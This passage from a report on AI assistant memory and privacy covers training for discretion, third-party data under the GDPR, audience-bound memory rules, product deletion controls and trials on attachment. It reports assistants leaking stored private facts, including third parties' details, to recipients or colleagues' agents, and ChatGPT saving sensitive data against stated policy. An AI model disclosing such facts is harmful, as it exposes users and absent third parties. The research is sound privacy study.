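Daniel's email to the landlord should therefore come out the same whether or not his depression is in memory. When the researchers trained a model directly on this rule, it became more discreet but also left out more of what the task needed. They did better with two "teachers", both copies of the model itself. One had read reasons for sharing the needed facts, and the other had read reasons for withholding the rest. Training minimized this quantity:

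λ × KL(π ∥ π_share) + (1 − λ) × KL(π ∥ π_withhold)

KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from a teacher's, and λ sets the balance between the teachers, usually at 0.5. This has the same effect as matching the product of the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, so a word stays likely only if neither teacher gives it a very low probability. If the sharing teacher gives "depression" a probability of 0.4 and the withholding teacher gives it 0.001, the combined score is √(0.4 × 0.001) = 0.02 before rescaling.

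After training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, included what was needed and withheld the rest in 55% of its answers, up from 36%, compared with 45% for CI-RL. On CIMemories, the trained model's violations stayed below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without training and 21% with CI-RL. The gains were smaller on PrivacyLens, a test of agents that use tools, where the model leaked information in 47% of scenarios, down from 57%. The model was also trained on CI-RL's machine-written examples, including any labeling errors in them.

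Tamber and colleagues used human judgments instead. During training, a copy of the original model read what people had said about earlier messages for the same task, then compared candidate messages. For Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, leaks fell from 56.1% to 28.6%, and omissions fell slightly, from 53.4% to 51.2%. About a third of the trained model's messages had neither problem, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5, a much more capable model that did not receive this training.

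Training can also make an assistant less discreet by accident. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, trained six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 8B, on 3,000 office-assistant exchanges. In one version of the exchanges, the assistant asked before looking in emails and files. In the other, it used them freely, which was appropriate in those exchanges. After training on the second version, the models' accuracy at choosing the privacy-respecting action fell by an average of 70% of its original value on PrivacyLens and 15% on CIMemories. Training on the first version had almost no effect.

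Ordinary data did similar damage on a smaller scale. Training GPT-4o-mini on empathetic conversations reduced its PrivacyLens accuracy by 24%, and customer support conversations reduced it by 17%, while math problems had no measurable effect. The empathetic and customer-support models changed by at most 2% on a test of harmful behavior, so a company that ran only standard safety tests wouldn't notice the loss of privacy accuracy. These are older models, but any company that tunes an assistant to be warmer or more proactive should test privacy again afterwards.

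### Who sets the norms?

All of these methods assume that someone can say what the norms are. In medicine this is fairly easy, because doctors have had centuries to settle them and professional bodies to enforce them. Personal conversations with a chatbot have no such tradition, and they are partly like writing a diary and partly like talking to a friend, a therapist or a search engine.

In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum evaluates new practices by starting from the established norms of the closest existing setting and treating any departure as suspect. She then asks whether the new flow of information serves that setting's values and purposes better than the old one did. Critics can reasonably object that this favors the status quo and that the result depends on which setting counts as closest.

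For Daniel, the choice of comparison often doesn't matter. A friend or therapist helping him write to his landlord would leave out his depression without being told, and the landlord wouldn't read his diary. The note to his doctor is harder, because a friend might add the depression to the draft, whereas a therapist would ask him first. A sensible rule would be to follow the norm where the comparisons agree and ask the user where they don't. The assistant would have to ask sparingly, since GPT-5's three personas failed to produce a firm label for more than a third of the facts in a typical CIMemories task.

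Companies also shape norms through their practices. If assistants routinely reuse health information, users will come to expect it and see it as normal. OpenAI defended its new default for connected health data by citing what most of its Health users had already chosen. Under contextual integrity, those choices are evidence of what users expect, but they don't show that the information flow serves the purposes of health care. At present, the company that benefits from the reuse mostly makes that judgment itself.

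Norms can also conflict. Tamber and colleagues considered it troubling that a label would have a job candidate volunteer a citation for improper medication records. It is troubling for the candidate, but if the job involves giving patients their medicines, the patients would probably want the employer to know. Applying contextual integrity means considering the purpose of hiring, which has to serve both the candidate and the people the candidate will work with. An assistant writing for the candidate will probably take the candidate's side, as a human adviser might, although a good adviser would also warn against lying on the form.

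People disagree about what counts as a leak even when they have no competing interests. Pairs of annotators in Tamber and colleagues' study agreed 78% of the time on whether a message leaked sensitive information. All of them spoke fluent English, so disagreement among users worldwide is probably wider. Training a model on their combined judgments teaches it something like the majority view. Daniel might talk openly about his depression and want his landlord to understand why he has been hard to reach, while his neighbor with the same diagnosis has told only her doctor. A model that follows the majority would write the same email to the landlord for both.

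## What happens to the other people whom users talk about?

An assistant may save information about third parties, meaning people who appear in a user's conversations without being the user. Suppose that Ines, the chemistry teacher, asks her assistant how to cover the classes of a colleague, Rui, who is on leave with burnout. The assistant may save "colleague Rui is on leave with burnout". Daniel chose to tell his assistant about his depression, but Rui has never used Ines's assistant, and nobody asked his permission to share this with it.

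Many of the problems people bring to an assistant involve someone else. Parents ask about their children's symptoms, doctors about patients and lawyers about clients. Connected sources add information about more people even when the user types nothing, since an inbox holds other people's messages and a photo library holds friends' faces. The privacy tests in *IDP-Bench* (2026) use information that belongs to several people, such as group photos, meeting notes, contact lists and shared calendars.

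Home devices can do the same. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) describes apps that let users enter relatives' health information and turn on heart-rate or sleep tracking, with no guidance on the relatives' consent. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people recall past conversations. The assistant has to tell speakers apart, because users often want to know who said something. Its memory holds information that belongs partly to other people, so its designers treat a visible recording signal, reviewable records and reliable deletion as requirements, not optional settings.

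### How often it happens

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, read 200 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser extension. They found real identifying information in 106 of them and noted whether it was about the user or someone else. Users commonly shared other people's details when a task involved friends, colleagues or clients. One pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions that included a staff member's name, email address and phone number. Another asked for a story about a named friend's sexuality. One user, though, replaced every name in a batch of patient messages with a placeholder.

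The 106 is not an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately picked more conversations with many personal details. Larger studies mostly count personal information without focusing on whose it is. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data, including users' own, in 51% of health conversations in donated ChatGPT histories. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found identifying information in 48% of translation requests, and people often need a translation of something another person wrote.

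Among the ChatGPT memory entries that Dash and colleagues classed as personal data, 41% contained names, some of them the users' own. The GDPR treats an entry about a user's wife as personal data, just like one about the user. This is enough to say that assistants hold a lot of information about third parties, but not to give a percentage.

Privacy tests can leave out facts about other people by design. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, requires every private fact in its tasks to be about the user. But assistants can disclose facts about a user's relatives too. In a small demonstration in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Gemini sent emails on a user's behalf and disclosed 59 stored facts, 71% of the total, to a recipient at least once. These facts hadn't come up in the conversations behind the emails, and they included relatives' names and the mother's maiden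 name, which some banks use as a security question.

### What Rui can do about it

Rui gets no notice when the assistant saves the entry about him, and he can't see it because it is stored in Ines's account. If he actually has a back injury, he depends on Ines to notice and correct the mistake, and she has little reason to check.

On paper, a person whom a user talks about has some power over what an assistant saves, at least in the EU. The GDPR gives people the right to see, correct and delete personal data about themselves, even if someone else supplied it. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that saved memories usually sit in storage that a company can search, much like an ordinary customer database. The company can therefore at least find and delete an entry.

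The GDPR also requires an organization that gets someone's data from another source to inform that person, normally within a month. An exception applies where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. National Law Review's *Under the GDPR, Is an Organization Required to Distribute Its Privacy Notice* concludes that organizations that put people's data in AI prompts don't necessarily have to send a notice to everyone mentioned. An assistant's provider would presumably rely on the exception for Rui, since it has his first name but no address.

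Moerel and Storm say in *Data subjects as controllers* that the main chatbot providers already have dedicated channels for data requests. Rui could use one, but the provider would then have to work out which of its stored entries about people named Rui refer to him. He would probably have to name Ines, and an honest answer would reveal what she had said in private. The GDPR limits the right to a copy of one's data where it would harm other people's rights, with good reason. If anyone could look up entries about himself, a violent husband could find out whether his wife had asked an assistant how to leave him.

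### The household exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply when an individual handles data for a purely personal or household activity. When Ines asks at home about her son's allergy, she doesn't owe Tomás a privacy notice. Her question about Rui's classes is less clearly exempt, because it is partly about work. In guidance from 2009, EU regulators drew a similar line for social networks, based on whether a person was acting for a company or pursuing commercial, political or charitable goals. A doctor who pastes in a patient's file is clearly outside the exemption.

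The exemption protects Ines, but it may not protect the company that runs her assistant. The preamble to the GDPR says that the law applies to organizations that provide the means for people to process data for personal or household purposes. The main legal question is who counts as the "controller", the person or organization that decides why and how to process the data and must answer requests like Rui's.

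In 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that language models don't store personal data. It concluded that whoever deploys a chatbot, not the provider of the model, should handle requests about the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Moerel and Storm apply this reasoning to a consumer chatbot. If the user counts as the one deploying it, she is responsible but exempt, the provider is not responsible, and Rui has nobody to send a request to. They think this result is wrong, mainly because the user has no real influence over how the chatbot works beyond choosing to use it.

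Regulators have mostly taken the same view. The ChatGPT taskforce of the EDPB (2024), the body that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, wrote that OpenAI can't use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for their inputs, and should expect that people will "sooner or later" enter personal data. The taskforce also wrote that a company can't excuse a breach by saying that compliance is technically impossible. *Do LLMs store personal data?*, an article from IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reaches the same conclusion from an EU court ruling that a search engine is a controller even though it has no control over what other people's web pages say.

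A similar problem arose earlier with email. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyze their messages for marketing, and Alice writes to Bob about Carol. The provider learns a lot about Carol, who has not agreed to the analysis. EU regulators said that processing a third person's data in such an exchange must also comply with the GDPR.

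The taskforce was writing about inputs that end up in the model through training, but it seems safe to extend its view to memory, because a memory entry is easier to find and delete than anything in a model's parameters. Health data is a harder problem for companies. A company can sometimes use ordinary personal data without consent, on the basis of its own legitimate interests. That isn't enough for health data, which usually needs the explicit consent of the person concerned, so storing a note about Rui's burnout would usually need Rui's consent.

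### When several people share one assistant

An assistant can also reveal what it remembers about a user to other people. If Ines's partner borrows her tablet and asks for weekend ideas, the assistant treats him as Ines and may bring up something she told only the assistant. The disabled users interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) asked for an assistant that lets only the right people use a given profile.

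Zhang and Ma (2026), in *MEMARENA*, describe a harder case, in which Bob asks Charlie's assistant what Alice said about her medical appointment. The assistant has to remember the answer and also decide whether Bob should have it. They simulated 50 people over 15 days and tested five small open models. When given the right conversations, the models often revealed protected information. With realistic memory software, they mostly failed to find the protected fact, which is why they didn't reveal it.

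The risk is greater in workplaces, because a shared assistant is useful there for what it learned from other people. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) presents 265 invented workplace scenarios in which colleagues hold different facts and an assistant has to make a decision, such as who gets a task or whether a patient can go home. Each fact has two labels, one for whether it should affect the decision and one for who may see it. A scheduler needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she is at the doctor's.

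In the main memory experiment, every worker had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers compared agents without memory to agents that each had a private store and also shared one that all of them could read and write. With memory, the agents gathered 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more of the facts they needed, depending on how strongly their instructions stressed privacy. But they also violated the "who may see it" label for 35.6–50.0% of the facts that someone wasn't supposed to see, up from 14.9–28.0% without memory.

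After the same change, the share of inappropriate facts in messages between agents fell from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strictest instructions, because the agents read the shared store instead of asking each other. A company that monitored only these messages would conclude that memory had improved privacy.

These rates could overstate how often colleagues learn things they shouldn't. Storing a fact where the wrong colleague's agent can read it counts as a violation, even if the colleague never learns it, and one exposure in three runs is enough. Human annotators agreed with the visibility labels 80.6% of the time. The rates could also understate the problem in some offices, because everyone in the scenarios cooperates and nobody pries.

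When one GPT-5.6 Sol agent served everybody, it passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact the task needed. Rui's burnout is such a detail, since his colleagues need to know that he is away. Supplying a cleaned-up version of each fact, along with a privacy warning, substantially reduced violations, but someone has to know in advance which details to remove.

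Filtering the agent's output also helped. The better of two filters cut inappropriate disclosures from 24.8% to about 6%, but lowered the share of needed facts gathered from 97.0% to 77.9%.

### Checking who is present

The alternative is to stop the model from reading a memory in the wrong company. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes that each memory carry a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The software then loads a memory m into a conversation C only if everyone now present is on that list:

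V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

V(C) is the set of people in the conversation, Aud(m) is the memory's original audience, and ⊆ means that the first set lies entirely inside the second. Suppose Ines's assistant also takes part in her chats with Rui and another colleague, Marta:

| Who is present now | "Staff meeting is on Thursday", said to all three | "Rui has burnout", said by Rui to Ines | "Ines wants a new job", typed by Ines alone |
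|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Loads | Loads | Loads |
| Ines and Rui | Loads | Loads | Stays out |
| Ines and Marta | Loads | Stays out | Stays out |
| Someone the software can't identify | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |

A follow-up, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), extends the rule to summaries. A summary that mixes the first two facts can be shared only with Ines and Rui, the people in both audiences. An audience can grow only if someone with authority explicitly allows it for that one item.

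The rule excludes forbidden memories by design, so it is unsurprising that none got through in 79 invented scenarios or in 200,000 prompts drawn from 10,000 invented conversation histories. Ordinary search by relevance put forbidden memories in 82% of its prompts. The more informative result is that the rule didn't stop the assistant from finding permitted memories. Its top five results included 30 percentage points more of what the people present were entitled to see than those of relevance search, because forbidden items no longer took up places. One independent researcher did both studies, using only synthetic data.

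The rule also has drawbacks. If Rui and Marta each learned something separately, the assistant won't mention it in a chat with both of them. If Daniel told his assistant about his depression when he was alone, he would have to approve its use in a note to his doctor, because she isn't in the audience. The software also relies on the messaging service to identify who is present, so it would treat a partner using Ines's unlocked tablet as Ines.

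The rule's main limit for third parties is that it depends on who heard a fact, not whom the fact is about. If Ines types in Rui's diagnosis herself, the assistant can't share it with Marta, but it can't share it with Rui either. If she gossips about him in a chat with Marta, the assistant may bring up the gossip with Marta indefinitely.

### Diaries and friends

People have always written about each other in diaries and told their friends about difficult colleagues, and hardly anyone thinks they need permission. This is a good argument against requiring users to get consent before they discuss someone with an assistant. A user's own life includes other people, and a consent rule would be worst for the users who most need advice, such as someone with a violent partner.

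But unlike a diary, a chatbot is run by a company that can use what people write in it. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies trained on consumer chats by default and reserved the right to have people read them. Reviewed chats could be kept for up to three years after the user deleted them. OpenAI had begun testing ads in the United States that, with memory on, could draw on past chats and stored memories. Christakis studied what the companies said, not what they did, and found no sign of widespread abuse. Still, a reviewer could read about Rui's burnout, or it could help to select an ad.

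Unlike the assistant, which has only Ines's account, a friend may know Rui, doubt Ines's version, and hear his side next week. She also forgets most of what she hears and usually knows not to repeat it in an email.

Email providers have stored this sort of gossip for decades, but memory adds a step in which software picks out the remark and rewrites it as a statement for later use. Ines may have typed "I think Rui might be burned out", and the saved entry may drop the "I think". The company designs that step, so it makes more sense to put the duty on the company than on Ines. Its software could save "a colleague is away until March", which is all she needs to plan the classes.

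## How much control do users have over what is remembered?

Ines can correct or delete what her assistant has stored about her, because ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all have settings for this. But a setting that seems to delete a fact may only hide it, and the same action can have different results in different assistants. Rui depends on Ines to correct what her assistant has stored about him.

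### ChatGPT's controls

As of late October 2026, users can check what ChatGPT remembers by reading the memory summary in settings or by asking ChatGPT. Some personalized answers also include a "Sources" list showing the chat, file or email that contributed. None of these gives a complete record. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that Sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. Before the summary replaced the list of saved memories, Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, described asking ChatGPT what it knew about the writer's personal life and getting a reply that didn't fully match the list.

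A user can fix a mistake by typing a correction into the summary, though later answers may not reflect it. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask questions one at a time. The instruction appeared among the saved memories, but ChatGPT didn't reliably follow it.

Turning off memory in ChatGPT doesn't delete past chats. If a user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats still in their history. OpenAI also uses some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off.

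Temporary chats in ChatGPT don't create memories. Before starting one, the user chooses whether it may read existing memories, and can't change this later. Saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary one, which ChatGPT may then remember. Users can also give a project, which is a group of related chats, "project-only memory", so that chats inside and outside the project can't draw on each other.

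### Removing one fact

Suppose Daniel wants ChatGPT to forget his depression. He first mentioned it in a chat in the spring, and ChatGPT created a saved memory about it. It has come up in other chats since then, one of which he archived. He has also uploaded a doctor's letter, and his connected Gmail account contains an email about an appointment.

| What Daniel does | Where the fact can remain |
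|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Everywhere, though ChatGPT should bring it up less |
| Deletes the spring chat | The saved memory made from it, and all the other sources |
| Deletes the saved memory | Other chats, the summary, the letter, the email, and OpenAI's logs for up to 30 days |
| Deletes it from the summary | Other chats, the letter and the email |
| Deletes the other chats, including the archived one | The letter and the email |
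| Deletes the letter from his ChatGPT files | The email |
| Disconnects Gmail | The inbox itself, which ChatGPT can no longer read |

Even then, OpenAI says the changes can take time to reach every part of the system. Daniel also has to remember which chats mention his depression. If he disconnects Gmail, he can no longer use his inbox in ChatGPT for anything else, so he might prefer to delete the one email. The "Delete and turn off memory" option clears the information shown in the summary in one step, but it also removes the memories he wants to keep and doesn't delete his chats.

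Some of this work is hard to avoid. If Daniel wants to keep a chat about his sleep that mentions depression, no software can erase the fact and leave the chat intact. But a company could show him every place it found the fact and let him choose what to delete, instead of making him search.

### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude shows users exactly what it remembers, as a list of topics that they can edit or delete. They can also pause memory, or reset it to permanently delete all memories. After a pause, Claude doesn't go back and learn from conversations held during it, unlike ChatGPT.

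Gemini draws on the chats in the user's activity history, so deleting a chat stops Gemini from using the information in it. If the same fact is in a connected app, the user also has to disconnect the app. According to Google's March 2026 instructions, Gemini's answers may not change until days after someone deletes an email or photo.

Copilot has a list of saved memories with a delete button next to each. These settings are for the personal version of the app that Microsoft released in August 2026:

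| Assistant | What the user can inspect | What deleting a chat does | Sensitive topics, such as health |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, which may omit details | Leaves any separate saved memory | May appear in memory if the user shares them |
| Claude | A list of topics | Leaves the memories made from it | Not saved unless the user opts in |
| Gemini | Past chats and saved instructions | Stops Gemini from using that chat | May be used for personalization |
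| Copilot | A list of saved memories | Removes it from the history; saved memories have their own delete button | Not remembered, according to a Microsoft FAQ |

The last column lists the companies' stated intentions. ChatGPT used to save sensitive information unasked despite OpenAI's policy, so outsiders would need to test whether Claude and Copilot follow their rules before relying on those rules.

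The assistants also differ in how they treat a single private conversation. Turning off memory for one Claude chat stops Claude from reading or saving memories in it. Turning off Personal Intelligence for a Gemini chat only stops Gemini from reading memories in it. Gemini can still use that chat to personalize a later one, so a user who wants to prevent both has to start a temporary chat. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them.

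Unlike ChatGPT, Gemini also ties memory to training. A setting called "Keep Activity" controls both whether Google saves a user's chats, which Gemini's memory requires, and whether Google may train on them. A user who turns it off to avoid training loses memory of new chats, as well as connections to Gmail and other Workspace apps.

### When the settings change

Several controls changed in effect during 2026. Under Claude's older memory system, deleting a chat also removed its contents from memory, usually within a day. Under the newer one, as Anthropic explained in August 2026, memories from a deleted chat stay until the user deletes them separately. Someone who learned the old rule could delete a painful conversation and reasonably but wrongly believe that it was also gone from Claude's memory.

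In August, each Claude project had a separate memory. By November, Claude could use memories from a project in chats outside it, and vice versa, unless the user turned off a setting on the project's page. Anthropic also changed what happened when an employer switched off memory. In August, Claude immediately deleted everyone's memories. By November, it kept them for possible later use, and employees couldn't see or delete them while memory was off. Keeping them protects people from losing their memories if an administrator switches memory off by mistake, but it also removes employees' control when they might most want it.

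Turning off personalization in Microsoft's earlier Copilot app made it forget its memories, but turning off saved memories in the new app doesn't delete them. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work, turning off inferences from past chats deletes what it had already inferred. Microsoft says those memories come back if the user turns the setting on again within 30 days.

### What people believe and what they do

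People can only use these controls well if they have a roughly accurate idea of what an assistant stores. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China aged 19 to 27, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT. A substantial group thought memory lasted only for a single chat, and some opened a new chat to clear it. Others thought memory worked by training the model on their conversations, so they worried that their information might reach other users. One participant didn't know whether ChatGPT had memory.

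People who believe a new chat starts with no memory of earlier ones have no reason to look for a delete button. The study is too small to show how common this belief is, and its interviews predate the 2026 redesigns. But some participants had technical training, and one was an AI researcher, so the confusion isn't limited to people who know little about computers.

Few studies have measured how many people change their settings. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research by Malki and colleagues, who found that people made little use of assistants' privacy controls and often misunderstood what deletion and opting out of training would do. The best recent figures come from *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement with Generative AI Chatbots* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month.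 Each participant saw four of nine common controls and said whether they had used them in such conversations.

| Control | Had used it |
|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 46% |
| Delete the account and its data | 25% |
| Opt out of model training | 14% |
| Process conversations only on the user's own device | 4% |

These answers are self-reported, and perhaps few chatbots offer the last option. Participants regularly discussed sensitive subjects with chatbots, so they probably had more reason than most users to delete things. Even so, more than half hadn't deleted any of these conversations.

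Kwesi and colleagues also asked how much each control would change people's willingness to use a chatbot for support and their sense of being protected. People rated being able to delete conversations much higher on both measures than being able to turn memory off. The odds of a higher rating for the memory switch were 0.40 times those for deletion on willingness and 0.32 times on protection. So if half of people said that deletion would make them more willing, roughly 29% would say so about the memory switch. Some participants were torn, because turning memory off protects their privacy but also prevents the assistant from learning about them over time.

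This result compares controls with each other, so it doesn't mean that a memory switch discourages people. The scenarios were hypothetical, and someone in distress might act differently. But the result suggests people feel safest with a button that removes something, although deleting a chat in ChatGPT and Claude can leave a memory of it behind.

About one in six participants (59 people) thought that no control offered meaningful protection. "I can delete my Facebook account, but I can't make them delete their copy," one said. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) also found that respondents tended to disagree that their chats would stay private, yet many had discussed their health, finances or legal problems with ChatGPT. People seem to share such information despite their distrust, perhaps because they need the help.

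### What happens when people see what an assistant could infer

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their exported chats. For example, it might conclude from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the user felt under pressure at work. Each person rated about 12 conclusions. They chose half themselves, and the tool picked the rest from those it classified as most sensitive.

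The participants were more curious than upset. Across 215 ratings, their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they considered 77% of the conclusions accurate. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort averaged only 1.74 for the 23 conclusions that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 4.82 for the 82 that scored lowest on intrusiveness and surprise.

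People thought 23 of 166 accurate conclusions were not worth the system knowing. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't want it to remember anything about family. Some wanted to correct mistakes, such as a habit that ChatGPT had inferred from a single request. Others were content for ChatGPT to keep a fact but wanted to limit who else could use it. Average comfort was 3.75 for use by the AI company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on the user's behalf.

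These were not ChatGPT's own memories. Most participants used AI daily and said they were familiar with it, and people who volunteer to have software analyze their chats may be unusually comfortable with that. Still, the difference between recipients matters for current products, because the new Copilot app may use saved memories to choose ads, and the setting that stops this is separate from the one for memory.

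### Legal rights, and a court order

The GDPR's rights to see, correct and erase personal data go further than the settings. A company normally has a month to respond to a request. The copy it supplies can include details that a summary leaves out, such as the wording of individual memories, which Dash and colleagues found in their participants' files.

Loomba and Leong point out that companies must also keep personal data correct and up to date, even if nobody complains. In their example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend, and the assistant concludes that the user's allergy is gone. California law gives people a right to correct their data, and it counts a company's inferences as personal information when the company uses them to build a profile of someone.

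The right to erasure has limits. It applies, for example, when someone withdraws the consent a company relied on, unless the company has another legal basis for keeping the data. Google says it relies on consent for Gemini's memory in the EU and the UK, which puts users there in a fairly strong position. But deletion doesn't remove chats that human reviewers have already read. Google justifies this by saying it has disconnected these chats from the user's account, although a chat that names its author could still identify that person. Deletion also doesn't reverse training. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, notes that xAI can't remove data that its Grok models have already learned from.

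The same paper argues that a single court order can override a user's privacy settings. This happened in May 2025, when a US judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. If a user deleted a chat in July 2025, it would have disappeared from their history, but OpenAI would have kept a copy.

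### Are better controls enough?

Joshi makes a good case for putting users in charge, because they know their own circumstances better than any developer and differ too much for one rule to suit everyone. Joshi wants users to be able to tell an assistant to use health conversations only when they ask for health advice, and never for work. This setting would help Daniel more than any delete button, because he wants his doctor, but not his landlord, to know about his depression. Projects offer a rough version, but only if he sorts his conversations in advance. *What should AI forget?* (2026) tested standing rules about what not to store against controls that users apply afterwards, but its 15 participants were too few to show how many people would bother to write such rules.

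Checking memory can take little effort. The 65 people in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 entries each, which take a few minutes to read. Monteiro's participants were also mostly comfortable with what they saw, so many people who never change a setting may be content.

Nobody knows how many users change what their assistant remembers, and the evidence on what users believe suggests that many don't know what there is to change. In Dash and colleagues' study, ChatGPT created nearly all of the memory entries without being asked, so the people who need to review them often don't know they exist. *Position* calls the companies' opt-out systems deliberately complex. The instructions show that the systems are complex, but some of the complexity comes from storing information in several places, and complexity alone doesn't prove intent.

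Controls can even make matters worse if they offer less protection than they appear to. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on a "control paradox", in which people with more control over their data disclose more and end up at greater risk. Their participants were most willing to confide in a chatbot that offered deletion. If deletion leaves a saved memory behind, the option encourages people to share more without giving them the protection they expect.

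Better controls are worth having, but they mostly help people who already know they want to change something. For everyone else, the default settings determine what is remembered. Claude's rule for sensitive topics is a reasonable compromise, if it works as Anthropic describes. Daniel's depression would stay out of memory, and the first time Claude declined to save something like it, he would see a notice asking whether to include such topics from then on. If he said no, he would have to mention his depression again when he wrote to his doctor, but that would take only one sentence.

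## Does being remembered make people more reliant or attached?

Suppose Daniel tells his assistant about his depression. A week later he asks about sleep in a new chat, and the answer takes his depression into account. He may feel known and find it easier to say more the next time. The worry about memory is that this process reinforces itself, with people disclosing more because they feel known, feeling closer to the assistant as they disclose, and coming to rely on it, perhaps in place of a friend or a doctor.

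The middle step comes from research on human friendship. Social penetration theory (Altman and Taylor, 1973) holds that people grow close by gradually telling each other more things, and more private ones. This may not apply to software, which has no private life to reveal in return. Memory could also reduce disclosure, because Daniel doesn't have to explain himself again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) suggest that an assistant with access to someone's past chats and emails could make that person feel understood with very little disclosure. People might then become attached without the first step.

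Surveys of ordinary users can't show whether being remembered makes people more reliant or attached, because people who confide in a chatbot every night probably differ in other ways from people who don't. Testing this requires randomly assigning who gets memory, which two trials have done over more than one session.

### Two trials that switched memory on and off

In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in September 2026, 992 people completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships. The topics moved from what they valued in a relationship to planning a difficult conversation with someone. Before the trial, everyone filled in a long survey about their personality, values, health, work and recent life events. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three versions of the chatbot:

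- The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, which a model rewrote after each session.
- The survey version received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the person's survey answers. It was the same profile every day.
- The comparison version received neither.

The researchers told both personalized versions to be subtle in using their information about participants and not to reveal that they had it. Participants still rated both as much more personalized than the comparison version (*d* = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the survey profile).

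In the other trial, a four-week study by Kirk and colleagues, GPT-4o summarized earlier chats for the memory group's model to read. The summaries covered the user's preferences and emotions, the model's advice, and anything the model had claimed about itself. Participants noticed this memory too. They rated the AI 83.6 out of 100 on whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for the version without memory.

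Here are the main results from the DeepMind trial. Each figure is an effect size compared with the version that had neither kind of information:

| Outcome | Memory | Survey profile | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot, averaged over five days | 0.03 | 0.08 | No |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 | No |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17 | 0.10 | Memory only, exploratory |
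| Self-rated disclosure over the whole study | 0.00 | −0.05 | No |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 | No |
| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 | 0.13 | No |
| Finding the chatbot creepy | −0.11 | −0.04 | No |
| Willingness to act on its advice, first day | −0.35 | −0.41 | Yes, lower for both |

"Exploratory" means the researchers hadn't listed the test in their plan before collecting the data, and didn't correct it for the number of tests they ran. If memory had no effect on anything, about one such test in 20 would still look significant by chance.

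The caption to the paper's main chart reports that memory reduced how creepy people found the chatbot and that the survey profile may have increased regret. But the paper's tests found no reliable difference in either, so the evidence for both claims is weak.

### Do people tell it more?

When participants rated how intimate their conversations were, memory made no difference. Intimacy rose day by day in all three groups.

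Akbulut and colleagues used software to count the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts that people revealed about themselves in the transcripts. The count rose by about 0.25 per session with the memory version and about 0.16 with the comparison version, a small difference (*d* = 0.08). Averaged over the five days, people revealed 3.34 things per conversation with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction.

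The researchers suggest that people whose assistant had memory may have shared more without noticing. This would matter because each extra detail can go into the next day's summary. But this test was exploratory too, and the count doesn't measure how sensitive the details were, so mentioning a sister who lives nearby and mentioning an affair could each count as one disclosure.

People may also confide in chatbots so readily that memory makes little difference. In the four-week trial, participants, half of whom used a chatbot that remembered nothing, rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, compared with 42 to 50 for the other signs of attachment.

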